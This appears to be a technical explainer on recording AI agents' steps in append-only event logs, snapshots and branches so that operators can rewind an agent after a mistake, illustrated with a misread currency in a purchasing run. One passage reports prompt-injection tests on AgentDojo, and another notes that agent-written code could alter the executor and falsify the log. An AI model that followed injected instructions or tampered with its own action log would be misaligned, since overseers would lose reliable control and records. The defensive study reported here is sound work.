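# Rewinding AI agents to an earlier state with event logs, snapshots and branches

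## How one mistake spreads through an agent's state

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task step by step, using tools such as a web browser, a database or an email account. A long task can take hundreds of steps. As the agent works, it builds up state, which includes the conversation so far, working notes, files and facts saved for later. Each new step draws on that state, so a mistake at one step can affect many later ones, and people often don't notice it until much later.

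One remedy is rewinding, in which an operator returns the agent to a point before the mistake and lets the work continue from there. To make this possible, the software around the model records every step and saves copies of the agent's state at intervals. Databases and version-control systems have used similar methods for decades. Agents are a harder case because a language model rewords what it passes on. By the time anyone notices a wrong figure, it may appear in several places in different wordings, and it may have led to decisions that don't mention it.

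### What an agent keeps between steps

The model keeps nothing from one call to the next. The *harness*, the program around the model, provides continuity by building the model's input, running its tool calls and storing the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. This harness first assembles the *context*, the text the model receives on one call, from instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a message for the user or a request to run a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the request and the result to the context, and sends the whole context again. Each context therefore begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a wrong statement at step 60 reaches the model again on every later call until something removes it.

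Harnesses usually remove older text from the context because space runs out. A model can take in only so much text at once, so harnesses use *compaction*, which replaces older parts of the context with a summary. In early versions of Codex, the model wrote that summary as ordinary text. Bolin explains that OpenAI's service now returns a shorter list of items, one of which is encrypted so that the harness can't read it. A search of the compacted context for a wrong price may therefore find no match even though the price still influences the model. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, which describes the company's hosted agent service, the harness can recover compacted messages only if it has stored them somewhere else.

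Many agents also write to two places outside the conversation. A *scratchpad* holds the agent's working notes during a task. A *memory store* keeps facts and summaries outside the context for use in later sessions. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes the usual cycle, in which the harness retrieves related memories and gives them to a model with the new messages, and the model writes new memories from both. In one of the paper's runs, a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. New memories can therefore be based on older ones, and *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) points out that an agent may treat a stored memory as established fact in a later task without going back to the interaction it came from.

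In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) count permissions, credentials, open commitments and task lists as persistent state alongside retrievable facts, since any of these can shape or authorise a later action. They observe that filtering the current prompt doesn't repair an error already stored in that state.

### A price in the wrong currency

Suppose a company's purchasing agent is comparing quotes for a laboratory pump. Supplier A asks €9,200 and Supplier B asks $9,900. At $1.15 to the euro, A's pump costs $10,580, so B is cheaper. The agent misreads A's quote as dollars.

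| Step | What happens | Where the error now sits |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | The agent reads €9,200 as $9,200 | A message in the conversation |
| 61 | It notes "A: $9,200, cheapest" | The scratchpad |
| 75 | It saves "Supplier A charges $9,200 for this pump" | The memory store, open to later sessions |
| 120 | The harness compacts the context; the summary includes "A preferred on price" | The summary that stands in for the earlier steps |
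| 140 | The agent emails a colleague to recommend A | The colleague's inbox |
| 180 | A user notices the euro sign | |

By step 180, deleting the message from step 60 fixes almost nothing. Compaction has already dropped that message from the context, so the model's next input is the same with or without it. The scratchpad still has the wrong price, and a session next month can still retrieve it from the memory store. The email has already left the system. Deleting the message would also destroy the record of where the misreading happened.

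Replacing "$9,200" wherever it occurs would go further but would miss the summary, which contains a preference and no number. It would also miss whatever the agent left undone. If the agent stopped bargaining with Supplier B after step 75, no text records the discount it might have got. To measure how often exact copies survive, Ameur and colleagues planted 35 secrets, such as door codes, in conversations and had a small model write memories from them. The model copied the exact secret into a memory in 14 cases and its topic in 22, so a search for the exact string would have found only some of the traces.

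An agent's stored conclusions can keep causing wrong answers after the fact they were based on has been corrected. Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, simulated a supply-chain assistant that received a stream of facts, some of them wrong, answered yes-or-no questions about them, and stored its answers. They later corrected the wrong facts. The assistant then answered 90.7% of 462 test questions correctly when they left the outdated conclusions in memory, and 99.6% when they removed them. Replacing the conclusions with unrelated statements of the same form and length gave 99.1%, so most of the loss came from the conclusions' content rather than from the extra text. The longer the researchers waited to correct a fact, the more conclusions the assistant had built on it, and the further correcting only the fact fell short of a full repair.

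Correcting an agent's history but not its data can be worse than correcting neither. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) froze agents that had just committed a wrong value to their task data, and edited the history before handing the task to GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5. When the edited history showed the agent entering the correct value but the task data kept the wrong one, the share of remaining targets that the models got right fell from 50% to 44%. A truthful note that named the mistake and gave the correct value raised it to 66%, against 51% with an uninformative note of the same length. The falsified history also implied that the step was finished, so the experiment doesn't quite test plain deletion, but it does show that the context and the rest of the state have to agree.

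The 120 steps between mistake and discovery are not unusual for a run that fails. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to the earliest fault that led to the failure. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before the visible symptom was 67% of the run's length. These figures are rough, because the model rated its confidence as high in fewer than half of the cases.

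### Errors that raise the chance of more errors

An agent can spread a mistake by copying it. Errors in its context can also make the model more likely to make new ones, including unrelated ones.

If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes *t* steps without error with probability *p*<sup>*t*</sup>. At 99% per step, a run of 180 steps has about a 16% chance of being free of errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether *p* stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers then replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, a chosen fraction of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only whether the new addition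 was right given the previous total, so a wrong total carried forward didn't count as a new error.

Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the fraction of wrong answers in the history rose. Length alone caused part of the decline over a long run, since smaller models did worse at turn 100 even with a perfect history. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 lost almost no accuracy from length, but planted errors still lowered their accuracy. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of past errors self-conditioning. They propose that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue an error-filled text with more errors.

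The exception was Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before each answer, which stayed accurate even when every past answer was wrong. The harness dropped old reasoning from the context, and the models didn't refer to their earlier answers in their new reasoning. Ignoring earlier answers works for a running sum, where each turn needs little besides the last total, but a purchasing agent at step 130 has to use its earlier findings.

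In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) ran a newer experiment that is closer to an agent's work. They used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and stopped runs a quarter or half of the way through. They then inserted failed actions with their error messages into the history and let the agent continue from the same situation with the same number of actions left. One inserted failure lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 4.7 percentage points, and three lowered it by 8.2 to 8.8. Neutral text of the same length also lowered it, and after subtracting that effect, the failures themselves accounted for a drop of 1.9 to 3.8 points. Removing one real failure from a history raised the success rate by 2.0 to 2.5 points, although some of that gain may come from the shorter context.

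These effects are modest, and they concern failures that produce an error message, which the misread price does not. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with plain wrong answers in their context and found much larger drops of 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding. But the tests repeated a question with a wrong answer to it already in the context, and some of those answers came from the user. A model can fail such a test simply by repeating the wrong answer. The result is good evidence that an agent asked again for Supplier A's price will say $9,200, but weaker evidence that it will go on to misread Supplier C's.

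Agents fix many of their mistakes during a run. In 727 runs that contained errors, *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that agents completed the task 60.0% of the time when they recovered from every error, 20.6% when they recovered from none, and 18.0% when they recovered from only some. Harder tasks probably produce more unrecovered errors, so the gap overstates how much recovery itself helps. When an agent met two errors of the same type in one run, it recovered from the later one 76.0% of the time, compared with 47.5% for errors of different types. Having an earlier failure in its context can help an agent handle a later one, so a rewind that removes the failure may also remove that benefit.

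### A bank account and its corrections

A bank account illustrates the design that most rewind systems borrow. Its balance can be computed by starting at zero, adding each deposit and subtracting each withdrawal. Each transaction is an *event*, an unchangeable record of one thing that happened. The *event log* is the list of transactions in order, and the bank only appends to it. The balance is a *view*, something computed from the log for one purpose. Another view might be the year's interest for a tax return. A monthly statement serves as a *snapshot*, a saved copy of the state at one point, because anyone who trusts it can start from its closing balance and apply only the later transactions.

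If a bank charges a customer $100 twice, it corrects the mistake by adding a $100 credit, and both the second charge and the credit stay on the record. But if the second charge also pushed the account below zero and triggered a $30 overdraft fee, the credit doesn't refund the fee, which needs its own correction. The purchasing agent's email and its preference for Supplier A are like the overdraft fee, because correcting the original mistake doesn't undo them.

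Database engineers developed an early form of this in *write-ahead logging*. Before a database changes its stored data, it writes a description of the change to a log on disk. After a crash, it uses the log to complete finished transactions and undo unfinished ones. The log's main purpose is to protect the stored data. In a 2005 article, the software writer Martin Fowler described *event sourcing*, in which the log is the authoritative record and the program computes its current state from it. Fowler noted that such a program can rebuild its state from scratch or reconstruct it as it was at any past moment. If an old event turns out to be wrong, the program can also work out the consequences of correcting it. Git, the version-control system that Linus Torvalds began the same year, added a convenient way to handle alternatives. Each saved version points to the one before it, so two lines of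 work can start from the same version and continue without affecting each other.

Agent builders have started to adopt this approach. Anthropic's hosted agents write everything that happens to an append-only log outside both the harness and the context. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) sets out the rule of preserving raw events and rebuilding derived memory from them. Its author follows this rule but acknowledges having no comparative evidence that it works better than updating memories in place.

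For the purchasing agent, step 59 is a *known-good point*, an earlier state that was free of the error, according to checks or evidence. To *rewind* is to make that state current again, so that the model's next context no longer contains the wrong price. A *branch* is a separate continuation from step 59 that leaves the original 180 steps intact for comparison. An operator who wants to keep the later work might instead append a *retraction marker*, an event that hides earlier events from the model but leaves them in the log, much like the bank's correcting entry.

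The bank analogy fails here because adding up the same transactions always gives the same balance, but a model can give different answers to the same context. *Recorded replay* avoids this problem by rebuilding a past run from its stored model and tool responses, without new calls. It will reproduce steps 1 to 59, and if it continues to step 60, it will reproduce the misreading too. A *live rerun* continues from step 59 with new calls to the model and the tools, so the agent may read the euro sign correctly or repeat the mistake.

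## Recording every step in an append-only log

Rewinding the purchasing agent to step 59 restores only what the harness recorded at the time. The event log must therefore contain enough information for a program to rebuild the agent's state at any step, and for a person to find the event where "$9,200" first appeared.

### One step as a series of events

A typical step produces four events: a model request containing the context the harness sends, a model response, a tool call and a tool result. If the tool writes to the scratchpad or the memory store, the tool result records what it wrote.

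Suppose the first 59 steps of the purchasing run produced four events each, so that step 60 begins at event 237. The model misreads the price in event 238, which might look like this on disk:

```
{
  "id": "ev-7f3a91",
  "sequence": 238,
  "time": "2026-11-30T10:42:07Z",
  "actor": "model",
  "type": "model_response",
  "cause": "ev-2b80c4",
  "payload": {
    "text": "Supplier A charges $9,200.",
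    "tool_request": {"name": "compare_prices", "a": 9200, "b": 9900}
  }
}
```

The payload holds the content of the event. The identifier stays the same if someone copies the event to another log. The sequence number fixes the order of events. The recorded time can't do this reliably, because two events can fall in the same millisecond and the clocks of two machines can differ. The actor is whoever produced the event, and the cause is the identifier of the event that led to it.

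Real formats differ on this last field. In GitHub's *Streaming events*, the documentation for software built on its Copilot agent, each event points to the previous one, which gives the order but not the cause. Stately's *The event log*, which documents a library for building agents, gives each entry a position and an optional cause.

Here are steps 60 and 61 in full, with sequence numbers in place of identifiers:

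| No. | Time | Actor | Type | Cause | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 237 | 10:42:03 | harness | model request | 236 | The whole context, including the quote from event 236: "€9,200" |
| 238 | 10:42:07 | model | model response | 237 | "Supplier A charges $9,200"; asks to compare 9200 with 9900 |
| 239 | 10:42:07 | harness | tool call | 238 | compare_prices(9200, 9900) |
| 240 | 10:42:08 | tool | tool result | 239 | "A is cheaper by 700" |
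| 241 | 10:42:08 | harness | model request | 240 | The context, now with events 238 to 240 |
| 242 | 10:42:11 | model | model response | 241 | Asks to save a note |
| 243 | 10:42:11 | harness | tool call | 242 | write_note("A: $9,200, cheapest") |
| 244 | 10:42:11 | tool | note written | 243 | "A: $9,200, cheapest" |

An investigator can trace the note in event 244 back through its causes to event 238, which has a dollar sign, and then to the quote in event 236, which has a euro sign. The misreading happened between events 236 and 238. Tracing causes also helps when a price appears several times. *When Agents Need to Consolidate Memories* (2026) warns that when one agent repeats another's statement, a reader can mistake the repetition for new evidence. If both statements trace back to event 238, they count as one piece of evidence.

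The cause field shows that event 241 triggered event 242, but the context in event 241 may run to thousands of words, and the log doesn't show which of them the model relied on.

### Computing the state from the events

With the events in order, a program can compute the state after each one:

S<sub>n</sub> = f(S<sub>n−1</sub>, e<sub>n</sub>)

Here e<sub>n</sub> is the *n*th event, S<sub>n</sub> is the state after it, S<sub>0</sub> is the empty starting state, and f is a function that defines how each type of event changes the state. Programmers call this repeated application of f a fold. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes an agent system built around a fold.

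For example, let the state consist of two lists, the agent's notes and its long-term memories. The function f adds the payload of a "note written" event to the notes, adds the payload of a "memory written" event to the memories, and leaves the state unchanged for any other event. Suppose the agent had one note before step 60, about Supplier B. After step 61, it wrote nothing until step 75, when it saved a memory in event 300.

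| After event | Notes | Memories |
|---|---|---|
| 236 | "B: $9,900" | none |
| 243 | "B: $9,900" | none |
| 244 | "B: $9,900"; "A: $9,200, cheapest" | none |
| 299 | "B: $9,900"; "A: $9,200, cheapest" | none |
| 300 | "B: $9,900"; "A: $9,200, cheapest" | "Supplier A charges $9,200 for this pump" |

The program recovers the notes and memories from before the misreading by applying f to events 1 to 236. A different function can turn the same events into another view, such as the context for the next model call.

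This works only if f gives the same result every time. It can't read the clock, draw a random number or call a model, so the harness stores each of the model's answers as an event for f to use. Stately adds that the log should record only what comes from outside f. Suppose f adds one to a count of quotes whenever a quote arrives. If the harness also logged "one more quote" as a separate event, a replay would count every quote twice.

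### Recording an action before carrying it out

Suppose the agent emails a colleague at step 140. It is safer for the harness to record the intended email on disk before sending it, a practice called write-ahead logging. If the harness sent the email first and crashed before recording it, the log would have no entry for that email. *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026), a system from Meta, applies this rule to every action an agent takes. Stately extends it to model calls, starting each call only after every earlier log entry is safely in storage.

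The rule narrows the uncertainty after a crash but can't remove it:

| When the harness crashes | What the log holds | What happened to the email |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tool call is on disk | Neither event | Not sent |
| After recording the tool call, before sending | A tool call with no result | Not sent |
| After sending, before recording the result | A tool call with no result | Sent |

The last two cases leave identical logs, so the colleague may get the email twice if the restarted harness sends it again, or not at all if it doesn't. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges the same gap in a system that otherwise repairs its log after a crash at any point.

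The harness can make repetition harmless by attaching the tool call's identifier to the request, if the receiving service ignores a second request with the same identifier. Many services, including ordinary email, don't offer this. By default, LogAct carries out each action at most once. When the component that runs actions restarts, it repeats nothing and appends an entry reporting the restart. The model then proposes ways to find out what happened, such as checking the sent-mail folder.

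Balakrishnan and colleagues tried this on an agent that was computing a checksum, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, for each of 2,000 folders. They picked a run that had become very slow and killed it after 1,184 folders. A second agent read the first one's log and output file and saw that 816 folders remained. It also noticed that the original code listed and sorted every file over a network drive, replaced that code, and finished the remaining folders in 0.36 seconds. This was a single demonstration, and the prompt had told the second agent to look for causes of slowness. Recovery was also easy because the output file showed exactly which folders were done. An agent that has to find out whether a payment went through may have no such file.

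### Keeping one order of events

The function f applies events in order, so two programs that append at the same time can make the state ambiguous. Suppose a network fault makes the purchasing agent's harness appear to have stopped, and a second harness takes over while the first is still running. Both read the log up to event 244, call the model, and try to add event 245. The log now contains two continuations, and the agent may email the colleague twice.

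The simplest protection is to let only one process append to the log and have everything else send it messages, as in L3M. Other systems allow several writers but control when they can write. In Stately's library, each write specifies the position where the new entry should go, and the store rejects the write if another program has already written there.

LogAct lets several components append to the log, but only one, the driver, is meant to propose actions. A new driver first appends an entry naming itself as the driver. If that entry lands at position 9 and a late proposal from the old driver lands at position 10, every other component ignores the late proposal. LogAct also allows only one action at a time, so a crash leaves at most one action whose outcome is uncertain.

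When the log is stored outside the harness, little work is lost if the harness fails. In Anthropic's hosted agents, a replacement harness fetches the session's events and continues from the last one.

### How OpenHands separates the log from the context

OpenHands is an open-source coding agent whose developers rebuilt it around an event log. Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK*, describe the result, a toolkit for building agents. It divides events into those that the harness turns into text for the model and those that it keeps for its own use:

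| Events the model sees | Events the model doesn't see |
|---|---|
| The system prompt (standing instructions), with the tool descriptions | Changes to the conversation's settings and status |
| Messages from the user and the agent | A request to compact the history |
| Tool calls, with the model's stated reasoning | The compaction itself |
| Tool results and tool errors | A pause by the user |
| A user's refusal to allow an action | |
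| The summary that compaction produces | |

Compaction shows why the division matters. When the history grows too long, the harness deletes nothing and appends an event containing the identifiers of the events to leave out, a summary of them, and the place where the summary belongs. Before each model call, the harness skips the listed events and inserts the summary. At step 120 of the purchasing run, such an event might list events 2 to 440 and contain the summary "A preferred on price". The model's context would no longer include "$9,200", but event 238 would still be on disk in its original wording. An operator could rebuild the context as it was before the compaction, or have the model write a new summary from the original events.

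*Events*, in the OpenHands documentation, separates an event's origin from how the harness presents it to the model. The harness sometimes adds its own message and presents it as the user's, so that the model treats it as an instruction. The event's source field still lists the origin as the environment, OpenHands' term for the harness's side. Anyone tracing a wrong instruction has to read the source field, because in the model's context the instruction would appear to come from the user.

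If the harness crashes, it reloads the conversation, applies the stored events and looks for tool calls that have no result. A lock keeps two parts of the program from writing at once. Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues found that all this takes negligible time compared with a model call.

The design doesn't use event sourcing for the agent's configuration and status. According to OpenHands' *Persistence*, the harness writes each event to its own file but keeps configuration and status in a separate file, which it overwrites on every change. If an operator switches the purchasing agent to another model at step 100, that file shows only the new model. The old setting is lost unless an event also recorded it.

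### Checking a proposal before it takes effect

Once the harness records intentions before acting on them, another program can inspect each one and refuse it. ESAA and LogAct both do this, but they check different things.

dos Santos Filho (2026), in *ESAA*, proposes that agents should have no power to write files or to append to the log. An agent can only submit a proposal in a fixed JSON format, the structured text used for event 238 above. An ordinary program, the orchestrator, checks the format and whether this kind of task permits the action. It then writes the files, appends the events and recomputes a list of tasks from the log. To verify a run, the program recomputes the task list from the first event and compares its fingerprint with that of the stored list. The paper gives as a rule that the event comes before any irreversible effect, although its step-by-step account of the orchestrator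 puts the file write before the append.

The paper reports two case studies. In the first, agents built a web page in 9 tasks and 49 events. In the second, four models completed 31 of 50 tasks on a clinical dashboard, producing 86 events in about 15 hours. The orchestrator rejected no proposals in either study, so the models can follow the format, but the studies don't show how well the checks stop a bad proposal. A format check would also pass the misread price, since {"supplier": "A", "price": 9200, "currency": "USD"} is valid.

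In the dashboard's log, the choice of events also limits what a replay can rebuild. Between the two studies, dos Santos Filho cut the number of event types from 15 to 5 and left out file writes, reasoning that a reader can infer them from the sequence. The 86 events take up about 15 kilobytes and mostly record agents claiming and completing tasks. They're enough to rebuild the task list, but not the text that any model received.

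LogAct accepts arbitrary program code as a proposal and checks its content. The driver appends the proposed action, one or more voters append votes for or against it, and a decider appends a verdict. The executor runs in a separate environment. It carries out the action only after the verdict, then appends the result. A voter can be a set of fixed rules or another language model.

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested the voters on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides hostile instructions in the material an agent reads. With an older model and no voters, 48.2% of the attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 81.4% of its ordinary tasks. A rule-based voter cut successful attacks to 1.4%, but it blocked so many legitimate actions that task completion fell to 49.5%. Adding a model that could overrule the rules raised completion to 78.4% without letting more attacks through. The average task then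 took 12.2 seconds instead of 6.7. These figures probably overstate the method's effectiveness, because the researchers had a model write the rules after it had examined the tested model's runs.

The voters in this test checked for hostile actions, not factual mistakes. A voter that compared the email at step 140 with the original quote might catch the wrong currency, but the test did not include one. The log is also reliable only if the executor reports results accurately. If code from the model altered the executor, later results in the log could be false. Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest comparing the log with the outside world to detect this.

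### What logs often leave out

A program needs the model's responses and the tools' results to rebuild the agent's state. A person also needs the exact request to find out why the model misread the quote, or to rerun step 60 under the same conditions. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies and sets out criteria for comparing logging methods. Under these criteria, a method counts as recording inputs and results only if it keeps their content, not just identifiers, times and a success code.

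The sampling settings, which control how randomly the model chooses words, are among the five parts of the request that are easiest to leave out of the log.

| Missing part | What an investigator of step 60 can't check |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Whether the instructions told the agent to give all prices in dollars |
| Tool definitions | Whether the description of compare_prices mentioned currencies |
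| Model version | Whether the provider has since changed the model |
| Sampling settings | Whether a high level of randomness made the misreading more likely |
| Provider-specific text | Whether the harness added other text for this particular model |

Sometimes a log contains only a pointer to data stored elsewhere. In examples from *GH-AWTrace* (2026), a dataset of logs from agents that run on GitHub, the log gives the path and size of the prompt file but not its full text. The path leads to the original prompt only as long as the file exists and nobody edits it.

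Other omissions are deliberate. *ESAA-Conversational* (dos Santos Filho, 2026), which adapts ESAA to keep a shared record of conversations with several coding agents, leaves out system prompts and raw tool outputs, partly to protect private material. In the purchasing run, such a log would keep the agent's statement that A charges $9,200 but not the supplier's quote, so nobody could tell from the log that the statement was wrong.

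A harness can also show information during a run without saving it. Copilot emits a temporary event that reports which model handled each call, but doesn't write it to the session log. The saved record of a tool result may name the model, but the record of a plain reply has no field for it. Tool results have separate fields for the full output and for the text the model received, which the harness may have shortened. If the shortened text had lost the euro sign, the harness would be at fault, not the model.

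Even researchers who keep careful records lose some of this information. *Scientific Agents* (2026) has complete records for 412 of 420 agent runs. Its saved messages include the model's name but not its exact version, and the sampling settings and the requests sent to the provider are missing. L3M stores its system prompt as the first record but doesn't store the short notes it adds for each model. OpenHands can log raw model calls, but according to its documentation, developers have to switch this option on.

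Some tools keep a fuller record of each model call. TRACE, the tool behind *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), saves the assembled context before each call, the request as sent, and every tool definition. It also saves both the model name the harness requested and the one the provider reported, because a provider can serve different models under one name. *inspect_ai.event*, the event format of the UK AI Security Institute's testing toolkit, has fields for the input, the tools, the generation settings and the raw call. *AgentRewind* (2026) stores much the same for every model call, and *Agentic process evidence* (2026) adds the harness version.

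A log can record all this without storing the whole context again at every step. LogAct stores the system prompt once and then only the additions. In a 30-second test task, its log came to about 80 kilobytes, 70 of them for the system prompt. But anyone who later wants the exact request has to reassemble it, using the same version of the program that assembled it the first time.

Some content can't be reused even if it is in the log. Providers return part of a model's reasoning in encrypted form, and GitHub describes these items as bound to their session. A branch that starts a new session from step 59 may therefore be unable to pass that reasoning to the model.

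### Reading old events after the format changes

A log can outlast several versions of the harness that writes it. Suppose the first version of the purchasing harness recorded a price as just a number, and a later version added a currency field. The old events lack that field, and editing them would defeat the purpose of an append-only log.

*Design (Un)Certainty and Decision Trees* (2020) names three common ways to handle events in an old format. With a weak schema, the program tolerates missing or extra fields. An upcaster converts an old event to the new format. With copy and transform, the developers write a converted copy of the log. Dudycz, a developer who writes about event sourcing, explains that upcasting happens each time the program reads an event, so the stored event doesn't change. The program has to recognise the old format first, and the easiest way is to put a format version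 number in every event.

An upcaster has to supply a value that the old event didn't contain, which can introduce errors. If the developers fill in "USD" wherever the currency is missing, the program will misread every old euro quote, just as the agent misread Supplier A's. Filling in "unknown" is safer if the rest of the program can handle it.

ESAA-Conversational had this problem during its own development. On 21 June 2026 its log held 570 events, and about 120 of them had no field identifying the agent they came from, many because they were recorded before the field existed. The command that searches the log by topic filtered these events incorrectly until the developers fixed it. Dos Santos Filho kept the compatibility code for the development log, but the public version starts with an empty log and doesn't depend on the old format.

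If the function f changes, replaying the same events can produce a state that the agent never had. This would happen, for example, if a new version of f discarded notes older than 50 steps. Stately stamps each log entry with the version of the program that wrote it, and replay stops with an error when the versions differ. To continue an old run under a new version, the developer starts a new segment of the log from a saved copy of the state. The automatic version stamp reflects the program's overall structure but not the code inside its functions, so a developer who changes only that code has to raise the version number by hand.

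## Snapshots and the cost of storage

Rebuilding the purchasing agent's state from the first event repeats a lot of work when the log is long, so many harnesses also save snapshots. To restore a step, a program loads the latest snapshot at or before that step, then applies the events between the snapshot and the step. Frequent snapshots leave fewer events to apply, but they take up more space, and in the simplest design each snapshot is larger than the last.

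### What full copies cost

Suppose a run has *n* steps and each step adds *s* bytes of events, so the finished log takes *ns* bytes. Suppose also that nothing ever leaves the state, so a full copy of it after step *t* takes about *ts* bytes. If the harness saves a copy every *k* steps, and *k* divides *n*, the copies take *ks*, 2*ks*, 3*ks* and so on up to *ns*:

total for snapshots = ks(1 + 2 + … + n/k) = s(n²/2k + n/2)

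The n² term arises because every snapshot copies all the earlier steps again. Doubling the length of a run roughly quadruples the storage space, while doubling *k* roughly halves it. A restore applies the events of at most *k* − 1 steps, because the step after those has its own snapshot.

At 2 KB per step, the 180-step purchasing run comes out as follows:

| Snapshots | Log | Space for snapshots | Restoring step 59 |
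|---|---|---|---|
| None | 360 KB | 0 | Apply steps 1 to 59 |
| Every 20 steps | 360 KB | 1.8 MB | Load snapshot 40, apply the 19 steps from 41 to 59 |
| Every step | 360 KB | 32.6 MB | Load snapshot 59 |

In practice, state grows less evenly. Compacting the context at step 120 would shrink later copies of it, and a tool that returns a long document could add far more than 2 KB in one step.

### How long a rebuild takes

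Applying events is fast when the state is mostly text. Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues measured this for OpenHands by passing all 39,870 events from 433 recorded conversations through the code that OpenHands uses to store events on a local disk. In these conversations, agents fixed bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark.

| | Median | Longest conversation (358 events) |
|---|---|---|
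| Writing one event | 0.20 ms | |
| Rebuilding the full state | 4.1 ms | 18.9 ms |
| Recovering from a crash | 7.4 ms | 32.1 ms |
| Storage | 380 KB | 3.4 MB |

Crash recovery takes longer than the rebuild alone because it also includes a search for unfinished tool calls. The paper's text gives a recovery time of under 20 ms for the longest conversation, but that figure fits only the rebuild.

At the longest conversation's rate of about 0.05 ms per event, rebuilding the purchasing run from all 720 of its events would take about 38 ms. Applying only the 76 events after snapshot 40 would take about 4 ms. No user would notice the difference, because a model call usually takes between 1 and 30 seconds. Snapshots save useful time on much longer logs, since 100,000 events would take about five seconds at this rate. They may also help when the events are in a remote store, which these measurements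 didn't cover. Some snapshots also hold things that can't be rebuilt from the events, such as files that a shell command changed.

Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues also compared the old and new versions of OpenHands over 15 days of live use. They report that failures caused by OpenHands' own software fell by 61%, from 78.0 to 30.0 per 1,000 conversations. The old version ran the agent and its tools as separate services that communicated over a network. Failed logins between the services, tools that weren't ready and dropped connections caused 64.9 of the 78.0 failures. The new version removed those failures by running the agent and tools in one place, so the drop is not evidence for event sourcing. Most of the remaining failures came from a compaction bug that the developers have since fixed.

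### Storing changes, or storing each piece once

A harness can avoid repeatedly copying the early steps by saving only what each step changed, plus an occasional full snapshot. For the purchasing run, the changes take 360 KB and full snapshots every 20 steps take 1.8 MB in total. Together, they take about a fifteenth of the space that full copies at every step would. As a run gets longer, the saving approaches a factor of *k*, the number of steps between full snapshots.

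Another method is to store identical content only once. The store computes a hash of each message, a short fingerprint of its content, and files the message under that hash. A snapshot is a list of hashes. With 32-byte hashes, snapshots taken after each of the 180 steps take up 0.52 MB instead of 32.6 MB, and restoring step 59 means looking up the listed messages without applying any events. The total still grows with n², but each repeated entry takes up 32 bytes instead of 2,000.

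Git stores an unchanged file once, however many versions include it. *AgentRewind* uses Git to save an agent's working folder after every model call and every tool call. It keeps these versions in a separate repository so they don't mix with any repository that belongs to the task.

How much storage is saved by sharing data depends on the size of the shared pieces. *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025) proposes naming each saved conversation by a hash of the whole conversation. Two conversations that differ by one message have unrelated names, so comparing hashes finds only exact duplicates. But each saved conversation also points to its parent, so a store could keep only the messages added since the parent was saved. *Memorix* (2026) shares whole files, such as the documentation for one version of a programming library, among the projects that use them. This cut storage by a factor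 of up to 22, because later tasks reused files prepared for earlier ones.

Snapshots of files and running programs can also store only what changed, since a single step alters only a tiny fraction of the total, as *DeltaBox* (2026) observes. Rewinding can interrupt these storage savings because CRIU, a Linux tool for saving running programs, normally has to make the first snapshot after each restore a full one, as *Planarian* (2026) notes.

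### How LangGraph stores an agent's state

LangGraph is an open-source library for building agents, from the company LangChain. A developer writes the agent as a graph of functions, which LangGraph runs in rounds called super-steps. The state consists of named fields called channels, one of which usually holds the message history. After each super-step, a component called the checkpointer saves a snapshot, which LangGraph calls a checkpoint.

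According to LangChain's *Checkpointers*, LangGraph writes the full value of every channel at each checkpoint by default. In practice, it can skip channels that haven't changed, which LangChain built into its Postgres checkpointer in 2024. This helps an agent very little because, as *Held While Waiting* (Sreenivasa, 2026) points out, the message history changes at every step, so LangGraph saves all of it again each time. Sreenivasa measured the processor time this takes on a laptop, with the checkpoints kept in memory. It grew from less than 0.1 ms at the first step to 0.56 ms by step 40, which is still trivial next to a model call.

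Storage space is a bigger problem. In *Delta Channels*, Runkle (2026) simulated a coding agent over 200 turns. In each turn, the agent wrote two 8 KB files, received a 5 KB search result and gave a short reply. Every fifth turn also included a 100 KB search result. The session produced roughly 8 MB of new material, but the full snapshots took up 5.3 GB. LangGraph 1.2, released in May 2026, introduced a channel type that saves only the changes, with a full snapshot at a chosen interval. With a full snapshot every 50 steps, the same session took up 129 MB, a 41-fold reduction. Runkle used a scripted model and kept the checkpoints in memory, so the test measures storage well but doesn't show how long a restore takes over a network.

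LangGraph applies the saved changes with a function the developer supplies, much like the function f used to rebuild state from a log. LangGraph may pass it changes one at a time or in batches, and the result has to be the same either way. For example, a function that keeps only the last note in each batch will keep two notes if they arrive separately but lose the first if they arrive together. Runkle warns that such a mistake produces a wrong state without an error message.

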